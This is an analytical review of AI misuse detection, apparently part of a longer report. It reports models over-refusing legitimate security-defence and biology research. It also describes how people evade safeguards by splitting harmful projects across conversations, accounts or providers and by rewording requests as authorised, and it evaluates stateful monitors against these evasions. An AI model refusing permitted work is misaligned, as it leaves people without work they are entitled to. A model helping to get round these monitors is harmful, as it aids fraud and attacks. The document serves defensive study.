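Missing complements affect both the probability and the uplift. Software for steering a rocket is of little use to someone without a rocket. But if a user describes a recent test launch, as the group in Yemen did, they already have the hardest complement, and their whole chance of success may depend on the software.

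How hard it is to get a complement, meaning something else needed to misuse an answer, depends on who wants it. A fraud ring can routinely buy a stolen list of phone numbers, but a teenager would have trouble getting one. A classifier should judge the difficulty for a typical misuser rather than the average user, because the people most likely to misuse an answer are also more likely than average to have the complements. This requires knowledge of crime that no single conversation contains.

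Specificity is probably the most useful clue, because the evidence is usually in the text. OpenAI's cyber policy for GPT-5.6 relies partly on specificity. It lets people debug software and look for flaws in code, but treats long chains of attack on other people's live systems as too dangerous for ordinary users. A specific answer also tends to have fewer honest uses, so one detail can both raise p and lower b. But some highly specific answers have common honest uses, such as a bank's letter to a named pensioner about her savings.

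Honest demand has to be measured for the particular answer, not for its general type. Millions of people want help with web design, but almost none of them want forged bar association membership cards, so the demand for web design doesn't justify supplying the cards. Honest demand for the company profile is high, so the rule will nearly always favour writing it unless the conversation suggests fraud.

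A provider could put all four questions into a policy for a reasoning classifier. OpenAI's published tests of gpt-oss-safeguard don't show whether that would work, because they measure whether the model labels content correctly under a policy. Those labels are easier to check than a forecast of what somebody will do with a web page.

### Imagined harms

Almost any answer could contribute to some harm. A train timetable could help a stalker, and a reasoning model can easily explain how. The explanation might require the user to be a stalker, the victim to travel by train, the user to know the route but not the times, and no other timetable to be available. If each condition has a one in ten chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is one in 10,000. Each added detail makes such a story more vivid but less likely. Refusing whenever an answer *could* help someone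 do harm will therefore produce far too many refusals. Basing refusals on how likely the harm is will produce fewer only if the model's estimates are sensible.

Very severe harms make the problem worse. Suppose a biology answer has an uplift of 0.01 and the harm would be 10 million times the benefit of the answer. The rule then favours refusing if more than one user in 100,000 would misuse it. A classifier cannot realistically tell from a conversation whether the misuse rate is one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, yet the first estimate puts the request right at the boundary and the second puts it a hundredfold below. In practice, the decision depends on how cautious the provider is in general rather than on the calculation.

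Security researchers complained about broad caution of this sort when Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM told SC Media that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" if they touched on cybersecurity. Anthropic had deliberately set a wide boundary, so such blocks don't prove that the classifier misjudged anyone's intentions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with newer safeguards, partly because the company now allows the model to look for software flaws. That part of the improvement came from a change in the rules rather than a better classifier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warns that the company's checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

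### Scores that aren't probabilities

A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, which is easy to mistake for p. Suppose a developer trains one on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it gives a request a score of 0.9. That score means the odds that the request is harmful are 9 to 1 if half of all requests are harmful. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds are 9 to 999, and the probability is about 0.9%. With the login page's uplift and severity, the expected harm is 9 using the uncorrected score and 0.09 using the corrected one, so the first would lead to a refusal and the second to an answer.

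Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds by refusal rate, so they didn't need probabilities. For most of their comparisons, they set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. This keeps the burden on users predictable and makes classifiers easy to compare. But a fixed refusal rate doesn't depend on how many requests are harmful or how bad the harm would be. A rate of 0.1% may be far too low for a subject where mistakes could start an epidemic, and too high for one where the worst result is slightly better spam.

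A provider seldom learns whether a login page was used for fraud, so it can't easily discover that a classifier's 30% estimate should have been 3%, as weather forecasters can by checking whether it rained. It can compare the classifier with human experts, as OpenAI did in training Safety Reasoner, but the experts never learned the outcomes either.

### Assembly with no trace in the conversation

A better estimate still needs evidence, and for many components the conversation contains none. Most of the conversations on GTG-15001's dating apps contained no such evidence, so judging the whole exchange would seldom have helped.

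The fraud ring can produce the same situation by splitting its requests across conversations. A classifier can raise its estimate of p with each request if the ring's members ask for the message, the profile and the website together, but it has to treat them as average users every time if they open a new conversation for each component. Suppose that 2% of senders of the translated message are scammers, the uplift is 0.01 and the severity is 50. The expected harm is then 0.01, compared with a benefit of 1, so the classifier correctly allows the translation and the ring gets its message.

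## Detecting components that accumulate across conversations

*Stateful detection* means keeping a record of each user's activity across conversations and judging that record. To do this, a provider needs a *correlator*, an identifier such as an account or payment card that it uses to link activity to one actor. The provider could then notice that the fraud ring's requests for the message, the profile and the website all came from one account, even if they were made weeks apart.

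The hard part is deciding what the record should contain. A heavy user may send thousands of messages a year, and the few that matter may look like the rest. Researchers disagree about whether to keep the most suspicious messages or a list of what the user has obtained so far.

### A benchmark for covert misuse

Brown and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark because existing misuse tests had two faults. A web search or an uncensored open-weight model could answer many of the questions, so those questions couldn't measure the uplift from a stronger model. Other questions weren't harmful enough for a model to refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of one leading set, and a user has no reason to disguise a request that the model will grant.

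The researchers therefore wanted questions that a safeguarded model would refuse, a weak model would get wrong, and a strong model without safeguards could answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to be more dangerous. They kept a question only if Claude refused it, several strong models that didn't refuse it agreed on the answer, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, leaving 50 biology questions. A similar process produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

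Scores on the biology questions correlated strongly with models' general ability in biology (ρ = 0.94), while scores on the older questions hardly did (ρ = 0.11). The new questions therefore seem properly difficult. But the researchers treated agreement among models as a proxy for correctness, so some of the official answers may be wrong.

GPT-5's success rate of up to 51% on the divided questions overstates the uplift. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets about 25% right, and the weak model that combined the pieces did about that well alone. GPT-5 therefore added about 26 percentage points. It also answered only 48% of the divided questions, so refusals still prevented much of the help. When the attacker used four larger open-weight models instead of the weak one, GPT-5 added at most 37 points.

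### Keeping the most suspicious messages

The same researchers then tried to detect the divided questions. They started with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and measured how often it gave a harmful request a higher score than a harmless one on a related subject. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. Llama Guard did it 71% of the time for requests that used tricks to get an answer, but only 60% of the time for divided questions. Training it on examples of both raised these figures to 89% and 76%.

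A provider could judge users instead of individual requests by having a classifier read each user's latest messages. This worked when about half of a user's messages were harmful. But a classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once, so if a user also asks many harmless questions, the earlier harmful ones no longer fit.

Brown and colleagues instead kept the 30 messages from each user's history that Llama Guard scored as most harmful, and had a model judge them together. With a larger model as the judge, the chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one rose from 71% to 86%. With the small trained classifier, it rose only from 76% to 79%, so a provider needs a fairly capable judge to benefit much from users' histories.

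The record also held up when harmful messages were rare. The researchers set each detector to catch 90% of the harmful cases and measured how many of its flags were right:

| Harmful messages in a harmful user's history | Precision, messages judged singly | Precision, 30 worst messages judged together |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
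| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

This is a large improvement, but more than four in five flags are still wrong. The method also assumes that a harmful piece usually looks at least slightly worse than a harmless message, which is plausible for questions about dangerous biology. But the ring's polite translation would score near the bottom, and the provider would discard it.

### Recording what the user has obtained

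In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) argue that a provider can't know in advance which harmless-looking outputs will matter, so it should keep all the relevant ones. Their detector, also called Magnet, works in four steps.

1. Experts list the components that various harmful projects need, which the paper calls capabilities. They group the list into categories such as phishing, and specify which components each category requires.
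2. After each conversation, a model reads the AI system's answers and marks every item on the list as present (1) or absent (0). The result is a row of ones and zeros, called a vector.
3. The provider combines a user's vectors into one record, in which an item is 1 if any conversation ever supplied it.
4. The provider flags the user when the record contains a large enough share of the components that any one category requires.

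In symbols, for a user with k conversations:

**record = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₖ**

**flag if (required components in the record) ÷ (required components in the category) ≥ threshold**

Suppose the list has six items, A to F. Category X requires A, B, C and D, category Y requires D, E and F, and the threshold is 75%.

| Conversation | Components supplied | Vector (A to F) | Record so far | Share of X | Share of Y |
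|---:|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | A | 100000 | 100000 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | None | 000000 | 100000 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | A, C | 101000 | 101000 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | E | 000010 | 101010 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | D | 000100 | 101110 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

The fifth conversation gives the user three of the four components of category X, or 75%, and the provider flags the account in time to withhold B but too late to withhold the others. The second conversation didn't change the record, and neither did getting A again in the third. The flag is easy to explain because a reviewer can see which components the account has and which conversations they came from.

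Isak and Dressman give the model that fills in the vectors only the answers, not the requests, because users can easily invent an innocent purpose, whereas an answer shows what the user received. They recommend tracking evidence of intent as a separate signal. That seems right, because some offenders reveal a lot in their requests. For example, the "Date Bait" fraudster gave "scammer" as an occupation in a request about tax, which a record of answers alone could miss.

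### Separate conversations and success rates

Isak and Dressman also tested whether splitting work across conversations helps a user. They took two harmful projects, one involving phishing and the other an improvised weapon, and tried each on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They counted an attempt as successful if the results met at least half the criteria on a checklist.

| How the model received the work | Average success rate |
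|---|---:|
| All in one message | 18.7% |
| Over several messages in one conversation | 26.0% |
| In separate conversations | 37.4% |

The three rates come from 1,080 runs, in which the researchers tried every combination of model, project and delivery method 20 times. Spreading the work across separate conversations succeeded exactly twice as often as requesting it in a single message. More than half of that gain came from starting new conversations, and the rest from splitting the work into several messages. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the work was spread across conversations, which supports the explanation that the models had less evidence of the work's purpose.

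The averages hide large differences. Using separate conversations made no meaningful difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol met none of the criteria for the weapon project, no matter how the researchers delivered the work. The experiment covered only two projects, so it can't show how often the method works in general. The 50% pass mark is also a convention, and it affects all three rates.

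### Magnet against two simpler detectors

The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, each representing one user's history. The first judged every conversation separately. The second kept the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history and judged them together. They summarised the results with the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

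F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The paper calls the test set balanced, and the percentages it reports exactly fit 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. The counts below are based on that split.

| Detector | Harmful scenarios caught | Harmless scenarios flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One conversation at a time | 75 | 3 | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
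| Compressed history | 121 | 7 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Keeping any kind of record made a big difference. Magnet did only slightly better than the compressed history, catching five more harmful scenarios and raising one fewer false alarm, and another set of 336 scenarios might easily put the compressed history ahead.

Isak and Dressman's better argument for Magnet is that repeated material can crowd other evidence out of a compressed history but can't remove anything from Magnet's record. When they repeated one conversation 25 times, the compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. The results for intermediate numbers of copies are erratic, though. With 15 copies, the compressed history did better, with 71% recall to Magnet's 62%. In theory, repetition shouldn't affect Magnet at all, so the variation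 suggests that the model filling in the vectors doesn't always give the same answer, or that the samples of 100 attacks were too small for precise comparisons.

### A full history can be worse than a short one

The compressed history in that comparison came from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), which had found that this kind of record did best. The paper introduces a test called CSTM-Bench, in which AI agents have jobs such as customer support or handling company data. Each agent has a written policy about what it may do, and the reviewer can judge a series of conversations against that policy. A general chatbot has no such job description, so the fraud ring's requests would be harder to judge.

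Azarafrooz tested the same model on one conversation at a time, on the complete log, and on a memory of the 50 messages that a program ranked as most informative. In the first set of attacks, each attack had at least one conversation that looked suspicious by itself. For the second set, another model reworded those conversations to look harmless where it could, while keeping details such as file names that might connect them. The harmless cases included ordinary work and work that resembled an attack, such as a legitimate job divided between two agents.

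| What the model read | Attacks found, first set (of 26) | Attacks found, reworded set (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms, lookalikes (of 14) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One conversation at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The complete log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| A 50-message memory | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The model did surprisingly badly with the complete log, which contains everything in the other two. It gave the evidence too little weight among so much routine work. It had enough room to read everything, since the longest log used less than 15% of what it could read at once. In six of the reworded attacks, the model noticed a problem when it read one conversation at a time but missed it in the complete log. However, it caught five attacks in the complete log that it missed when it read conversations separately.

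Azarafrooz treats all the numbers as directional because there are so few cases. The difference between three and seven false alarms out of 14 could be chance. The evidence is stronger for the broader finding that a provider can't solve the problem just by giving a model more history, because the complete log did worse than the memory on both sets and on lookalikes.

The reworded attacks usually presented the work as authorised, and the model often accepted this, much as models in the Talos logs accepted claims of permission. This supports Isak and Dressman's case for recording what users receive instead of what they say they want. But no independent researchers have compared the two designs. Azarafrooz found the compressed memory best, while Isak and Dressman found their own detector slightly better than their version of the compressed memory.

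### Whether reviewers recognise the whole

Even if the record works perfectly and a reviewer receives all the components together, the reviewer still has to recognise the danger they pose in combination. Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested this with software in *MOSAIC-Bench*. They wrote 199 sets of three work orders for AI coding agents. Each order asks for a routine change, but the three changes together leave a security flaw in the program. An automatic test tries to exploit each finished program, so the researchers knew which combinations were dangerous. They checked 100 of the positive results by hand and found no mistakes.

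Ten AI reviewers then read the combined changes and, on average, approved 24.8% of those that contained a proven flaw. When they could also search the rest of the program, they approved 16.4%.

The wording of the instructions mattered even more for some reviewers. Steinberg and Gal told four of the ten reviewers, and a small open-weight model called Gemma 4, to review the code as a professional attacker would and to name a specific weakness before rejecting it. These five approved between 3.0% and 17.6% of the flawed changes. Gemma 4's approval rate fell from about 60% to 11.6%. It also wrongly flagged 4.6% of 608 real changes from public projects.

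Reviewers who see all the parts together therefore usually recognise this kind of harm, especially when someone tells them to look for it. But the test favoured them, because they received the relevant changes without years of unrelated messages, and the flaw was in the code. The ring's message, profile and website contain no such flaw. An AI reviewer with all three might reasonably suspect fraud, but couldn't confirm it without finding out whether the company exists. Isak and Dressman also point out that the flawed code stays where the defender can inspect it, while a user who collects components takes them away.

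Steinberg and Gal also had coding agents carry out all three orders in one conversation, which kept the earlier orders in context. The four Anthropic and OpenAI models tested this way had produced exploitable programs 53% to 86% of the time with separate conversations, and 0% to 20% when one request described the whole change. Steinberg and Gal estimate that keeping the earlier orders in context closed about half of this gap, but the published rates for these four models imply that it closed only about 4% to 35%. An agent completing tasks evidently checks their combined effect less carefully than a reviewer whose only job is to look for it.

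### Linking activity across accounts

Both the 2025 benchmark's detector and Magnet need a reliable way to link related activity. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace every query to one user. Magnet links activity by user ID, and its test assumes that nobody spreads work over several accounts. Linking by account would have suited the Russian procurement manager, whose revealing briefings and ordinary price requests came from one account, but it would have worked less well against GTG-30006, which used 16 one-person organisations.

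A provider can instead link conversations by their content. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that gives every request a suspicion score. It then converts the conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups it with similar conversations from any account. If a group collects enough moderately suspicious conversations, or one request is suspicious enough alone, a second model assesses the group's most suspicious conversations together to determine whether they belong to one harmful project.

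The researchers hid cybersecurity tasks, divided into parts, among recordings of ordinary coding and web tasks. They counted a project as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless traffic for each unit of harmful traffic | Monitor | Projects caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Reads one conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Groups conversations | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
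| 100 | Reads one conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Groups conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping conversations helped at both levels and caused almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations still means refusing about 400 out of 27,200. Even the larger stream contained far more harmful work than a real provider would expect.

Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. Among other faults, they found that ambiguous conversations stayed in a group's memory too long and caused many false alarms. The researchers changed the design, but they don't consider the problem solved.

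The evidence on linking requests by content is mixed. *TwinGate* (2026) reports that a design for traffic that can't be traced to users outperformed earlier detectors. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that when nothing reliable linked the identities, all ten policies they tested either failed to stop divided attacks or refused too many honest requests. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) also casts doubt on relying on groups of similar requests. The fraud ring's requests would probably also be hard to group by content, because a translated greeting and a web page have little in common.

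### From 336 scenarios to a million accounts

Magnet's precision of 95.5% depends on a test set in which half the users are harmful. Isak and Dressman's figures allow an estimate of how Magnet would perform elsewhere, though they did not make the following calculation themselves. If the counts above are right, Magnet wrongly flagged 6 of 168 harmless scenarios, or about 3.6%.

If a provider had a million accounts and one in 10,000 were harmful, Magnet would catch 75 of the 100 harmful accounts. It would also flag about 35,700 of the 999,900 honest ones, so about one flag in 480 would be right, a precision of 0.2%.

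The result is very sensitive to the assumed share of harmful accounts, which nobody knows:

| Harmful accounts | Correct flags per million accounts | False flags per million accounts | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 (as in the test) | 375,000 | 17,857 | 95.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,500 | 35,357 | 17.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 750 | 35,679 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75 | 35,711 | 0.2% |

A provider could raise the share of correct flags by applying Magnet only to accounts that another check has already picked out. If 1% of those accounts were harmful, about one flag in six would be correct.

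The false positive rate is also uncertain. Six errors in 168 scenarios (3.6%) are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%. The harmless scenarios included failed attempts at harmful projects, and a provider would want to find a user who had tried and failed to build a phishing site. If some of the six errors were such attempts, the rate among ordinary users could be well below 3.6%. It could be much higher among security testers, who legitimately obtain many of the same components.

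False flags become more likely over time because Magnet never deletes entries from its record. Suppose a category has four components and a threshold of three, and an honest user has a 1% chance of obtaining each component in any conversation, independently of the others. The chance of a false flag is 0.3% after 10 conversations, 17% after 50, and 53% after 100. The provider could delete old entries, but then a patient offender could wait for them to be deleted.

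Long conversations cause similar trouble for detectors that check them continuously. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a monitor on harmless sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens and notes that such long sessions create many opportunities for a false alert.

### What a second review would have to achieve

A provider can't ban 35,700 honest customers to remove 75 harmful ones, so a flag can only justify a closer look. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the flagged accounts among the million would take one employee about 9,000 hours, or roughly five years.

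If a second review kept all 75 harmful accounts flagged, it could wrongly keep at most 75 honest ones for half of its flags to be correct. To do that, it would have to clear 99.8% of the honest accounts it reviewed. Gemma 4, the small code reviewer, cleared 95.4% of real changes under its best instructions. Reviewing flagged accounts would be harder, because every honest account would already resemble a harmful one.

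Several reviews in sequence could get closer. Suppose an automated reviewer flags 80% of the harmful accounts and 5% of the honest ones, and trained staff then uphold the flags on 90% of the flagged harmful accounts and 2% of the flagged honest ones.

| Stage | Harmful accounts left | Honest accounts left | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Magnet | 75 | 35,711 | 0.2% |
| Automated second review | 60 | 1,786 | 3.3% |
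| Staff review | 54 | 36 | 60% |

Staff would then have to read 1,846 accounts, which would take about 460 hours at the same speed. The provider would catch just over half of the harmful accounts and wrongly ban 36 honest users in a million. That might be acceptable for a serious harm, particularly if users can appeal.

The invented rates are optimistic because the stages may make the same mistakes. If a web designer has built a login page, written customer emails and set up hosting, the record of those components is accurate, and a second reviewer who reads only that record will have no better reason to clear the account than the first did. The later stages need different evidence, such as a complaint from a victim, a report from another company or a match with an account the provider has already banned. GTG-1002 gave Anthropic another kind of clue by sending several requests a second.

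The second review also has to establish whose activity the record describes, since people share accounts and criminals steal or buy them. It requires reading more of customers' private conversations, most of which are legitimate.

### Limits of lists written in advance

Magnet can detect only projects that experts have already broken down into components. Isak and Dressman compare it to antivirus software that searches for known signatures, which is precise about familiar threats but doesn't detect new ones by itself. A fraud ring that invents a new kind of scam may obtain everything it needs without matching a category.

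Experts also have to choose how specific each item should be. If the ring's category required "a website", every web designer would match. If it required "a website for an investment firm that doesn't exist", few honest users would match, but the model filling in the vectors couldn't tell that the firm was invented. The approach therefore works best when a project requires at least one component that is rare among honest users and recognisable from the answer. Some malware and weapons projects probably require such a component, but many frauds don't.

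Magnet also gives every component equal weight. Someone with three common components out of four gets the same score as someone with two common ones and one that almost nobody needs for honest work. A provider could give more weight to components that are much more common among offenders, and Isak and Dressman suggest studying such weights. But estimating the weights requires a representative sample of offenders, and providers have mostly caught the less careful ones.

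A user can stay below the threshold by dividing work between providers. If a ring gets two of four components from each of two providers, each provider's record reaches only 50%, and neither flags the ring at a threshold of 75%. Lowering the threshold to 50% would let both flag it, but under the earlier assumptions, the chance of wrongly flagging an honest user after 50 conversations would rise from 17% to 52%.

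## The cost to legitimate users, and access based on identity

When a provider restricts a component, most of the people who lose access to it are honest, because honest people send most of the requests. The loss is greatest in fields where defenders and attackers need the same knowledge. Security testers have to attack a system to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

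### Wrongful refusals in security and biology

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from people who defend computer systems. Its 2,390 requests came from a US competition in which college students protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

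Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent work. Models refused 43.8% of requests about strengthening a system's defences and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading activity logs. The researchers used software to search the answers for typical refusal phrases. They also counted answers that were too general to act on as refusals, so outright refusals were probably less common than these figures suggest.

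Models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim of permission, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%, which suggests that students mentioning permission mainly for sensitive requests is not the whole explanation. Some of the fall may be chance, because the researchers reworded requests that a model had already refused, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds anyway. They suspect that models have learned to treat claims of permission as a trick. The refusal rate was 50% for requests that combined such a claim with words such as "exploit", but that figure seems to come from only about ten requests.

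In the Talos logs, by contrast, claiming to have permission was often enough to get help with an attack. The models in those logs were newer, and users could keep arguing after a refusal, whereas each student request got a single answer. In both settings, the model could not verify the claim.

In biology, the rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on the filter. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested two filters on 300 prompts about non-toxic proteins. The general-purpose Llama Guard 3 blocked 11.3% of them, while the researchers' own biology filter blocked 1.0%. The biology filter was less reliable when dangerous requests were disguised as legitimate research, catching 92% of them.

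*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens research plans and refused none of 288 legitimate ones. With a sample that small, the true refusal rate for similar plans could still be about 1%. The researchers made the plans by varying the biological details in fixed templates, so the test provides little evidence of how the system handles ordinary wording. Elsewhere, they found and corrected two ways that phrasing caused wrongful refusals.

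*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and also found that wording was the main problem. The models refused a significant share of routine research. They responded more to the language of a request than to the biology, so they could refuse a harmless task that contained an alarming word and miss a hazard hidden in a data file. Making such a model stricter would turn away more scientists and might still miss the hidden hazard. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates misrank models on biology research.

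The rates also varied widely between providers, perhaps partly because their policies differ. *BioTIER* (2026) describes how some developers refuse broad categories of biology, while others allow more and accept a greater risk of misuse.

A blocked user may still get an answer from a weaker model. In August 2026, Anthropic was still sending Fable 5's questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and it acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic also redirects requests for penetration testing from Fable 5.1 to its Opus models. This hinders a professional less than a refusal would, but it withholds the best model from the people with the most demanding work.

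None of these studies covers translation or business writing, where restrictions would affect many more people. A translator for investment firms works on the same kind of pitch that scammers send. A large company that can't get a web page from a chatbot can ask its own designers, but a small shop may have to pay someone or go without.

People who suspect a scam paste in the scammer's own message, so a filter that reacts to that message could block the potential victim. People use ChatGPT to check for scams millions of times a month, so wrongly refusing 1% of those checks would leave at least 20,000 a month unanswered.

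### Biology work that passed the classifier

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biologists whose work could have served either medicine or weapons. The company doesn't claim they intended harm, and it withheld their names and institutions.

Anthropic's classifier worked as intended in the first two cases. It blocked a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. In the bird flu case, it limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models.

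In the third case, a scientist had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about how a family of viruses evades the immune system, which took about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences.

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through by design. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these users were trained scientists studying new molecules, largely for medical purposes. One asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports. That could be a sign of concealment, but scientists also have innocent reasons for being vague about unpublished work.

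Anthropic concluded that where a user's intent is unclear, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". This repeats the indistinguishability argument, but comes from a company that has seen real cases. Anthropic wants to offer its most capable biological assistance only through trusted user programmes, which it calls the only safe way to provide it.

The cases are good evidence against relying on a classifier alone, but weaker evidence that checking identities would solve the problem. The users were working scientists, some of them on state-supported projects, and an identity check would probably have confirmed that. To exclude them, a provider would have to judge them by their employer or country. Anthropic did something similar when it banned the venom and toxin accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, not for what they were researching.

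Judging users by their employer is also imprecise. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. But an employer can be useful evidence. The virus research in the first case was planned for a military institute, which was part of the reason Anthropic investigated. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company still didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

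### How verified access works

In a trusted access programme, the provider checks who someone is and what they do, then relaxes some safeguards for them. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
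|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it allows | Malware analysis, incident response, checking software flaws | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| What Anthropic checks | Identity or business registration, the work and, for organisations, basic security controls | Also professional experience and stricter security controls | Also authority to test such systems, in a review with the US government |
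| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised credential can apply for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent client work. A new firm may be just as honest but have less evidence to offer.

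OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals for defensive work on some models, including GPT-6 Sol. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations. It adds specialised cybersecurity models and relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Blue leaves in place. Even approved users have to switch Daybreak on before it takes effect.

For individual access, OpenAI requires a paid plan and a physical security key. It also checks a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. After finding a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told users to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

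Both companies have similar programmes for biology. Anthropic developed its programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. OpenAI asks organisations what they do and how they plan to use its models. It also made a specialised life-sciences model available worldwide to eligible organisations in September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Academic labs have a separate route, which OpenAI limits to US universities, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers".

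Approval doesn't remove every restriction. In all three cyber tiers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It keeps members' data by default to monitor for misuse. An earlier October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* says people must normally be able to review what the automated systems flag. Members of either company's programme can use their access only for their own organisation's work unless they get separate approval, and OpenAI forbids reselling access.

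In an invented example, 10,000 people apply for verified access, and 100 of them are dishonest. The provider approves 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the dishonest ones, which admits 8,910 honest people and 5 dishonest ones. The dishonest share falls from 1% to 0.06%, so the provider can allow answers that would do about 18 times as much harm if misused. The provider also rejects 990 honest applicants.

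If criminals then break into 20 members' accounts, the number of dishonest users rises from 5 to 25. In this example, the provider would gain more by protecting accounts than by rejecting the last five dishonest applicants. This helps explain why OpenAI requires a physical security key and why Anthropic limits the use of *API keys*, the codes that let software use a model at a customer's expense.

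The programmes do little about ordinary fraud, because neither company's scheme covers translation or web design.

### When an account isn't one person

Verified access and stateful detection both depend on knowing who is using an account. In many of Anthropic's cases, the account holder and the user were different people.

The application about immune evasion came from an account that a reseller used to relay messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers. These customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and the account's record combines their activity as if it came from one person.

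Suppose a harmful project requires four components, A to D, and the provider flags any account that has obtained three of them. A reseller spreads its customers over three accounts:

| Account | Who used it | Components in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A web designer (A), a translator (B) and a security tester (C) | A, B, C | Flagged, though nobody has more than one component |
| 2 | A fraud ring | A, B | Not flagged |
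| 3 | The same fraud ring | C, D | Not flagged, though the ring has all four |

The relay has created a false pattern in the first account and hidden a real one in the other two. Under the assumptions used earlier for Magnet, an honest user with 50 conversations has a 17% chance of being falsely flagged. If 12 such users share an account, the chance that the account is falsely flagged is over 99.9%.

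A thief who uses a stolen API key mixes harmful requests with an honest customer's work. One hacktivist ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. Each owner's record contained some of the attacker's requests, but possibly not enough to reveal the campaign. A provider that closed one of these accounts would punish the victim of the theft. In another case, extortionists used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

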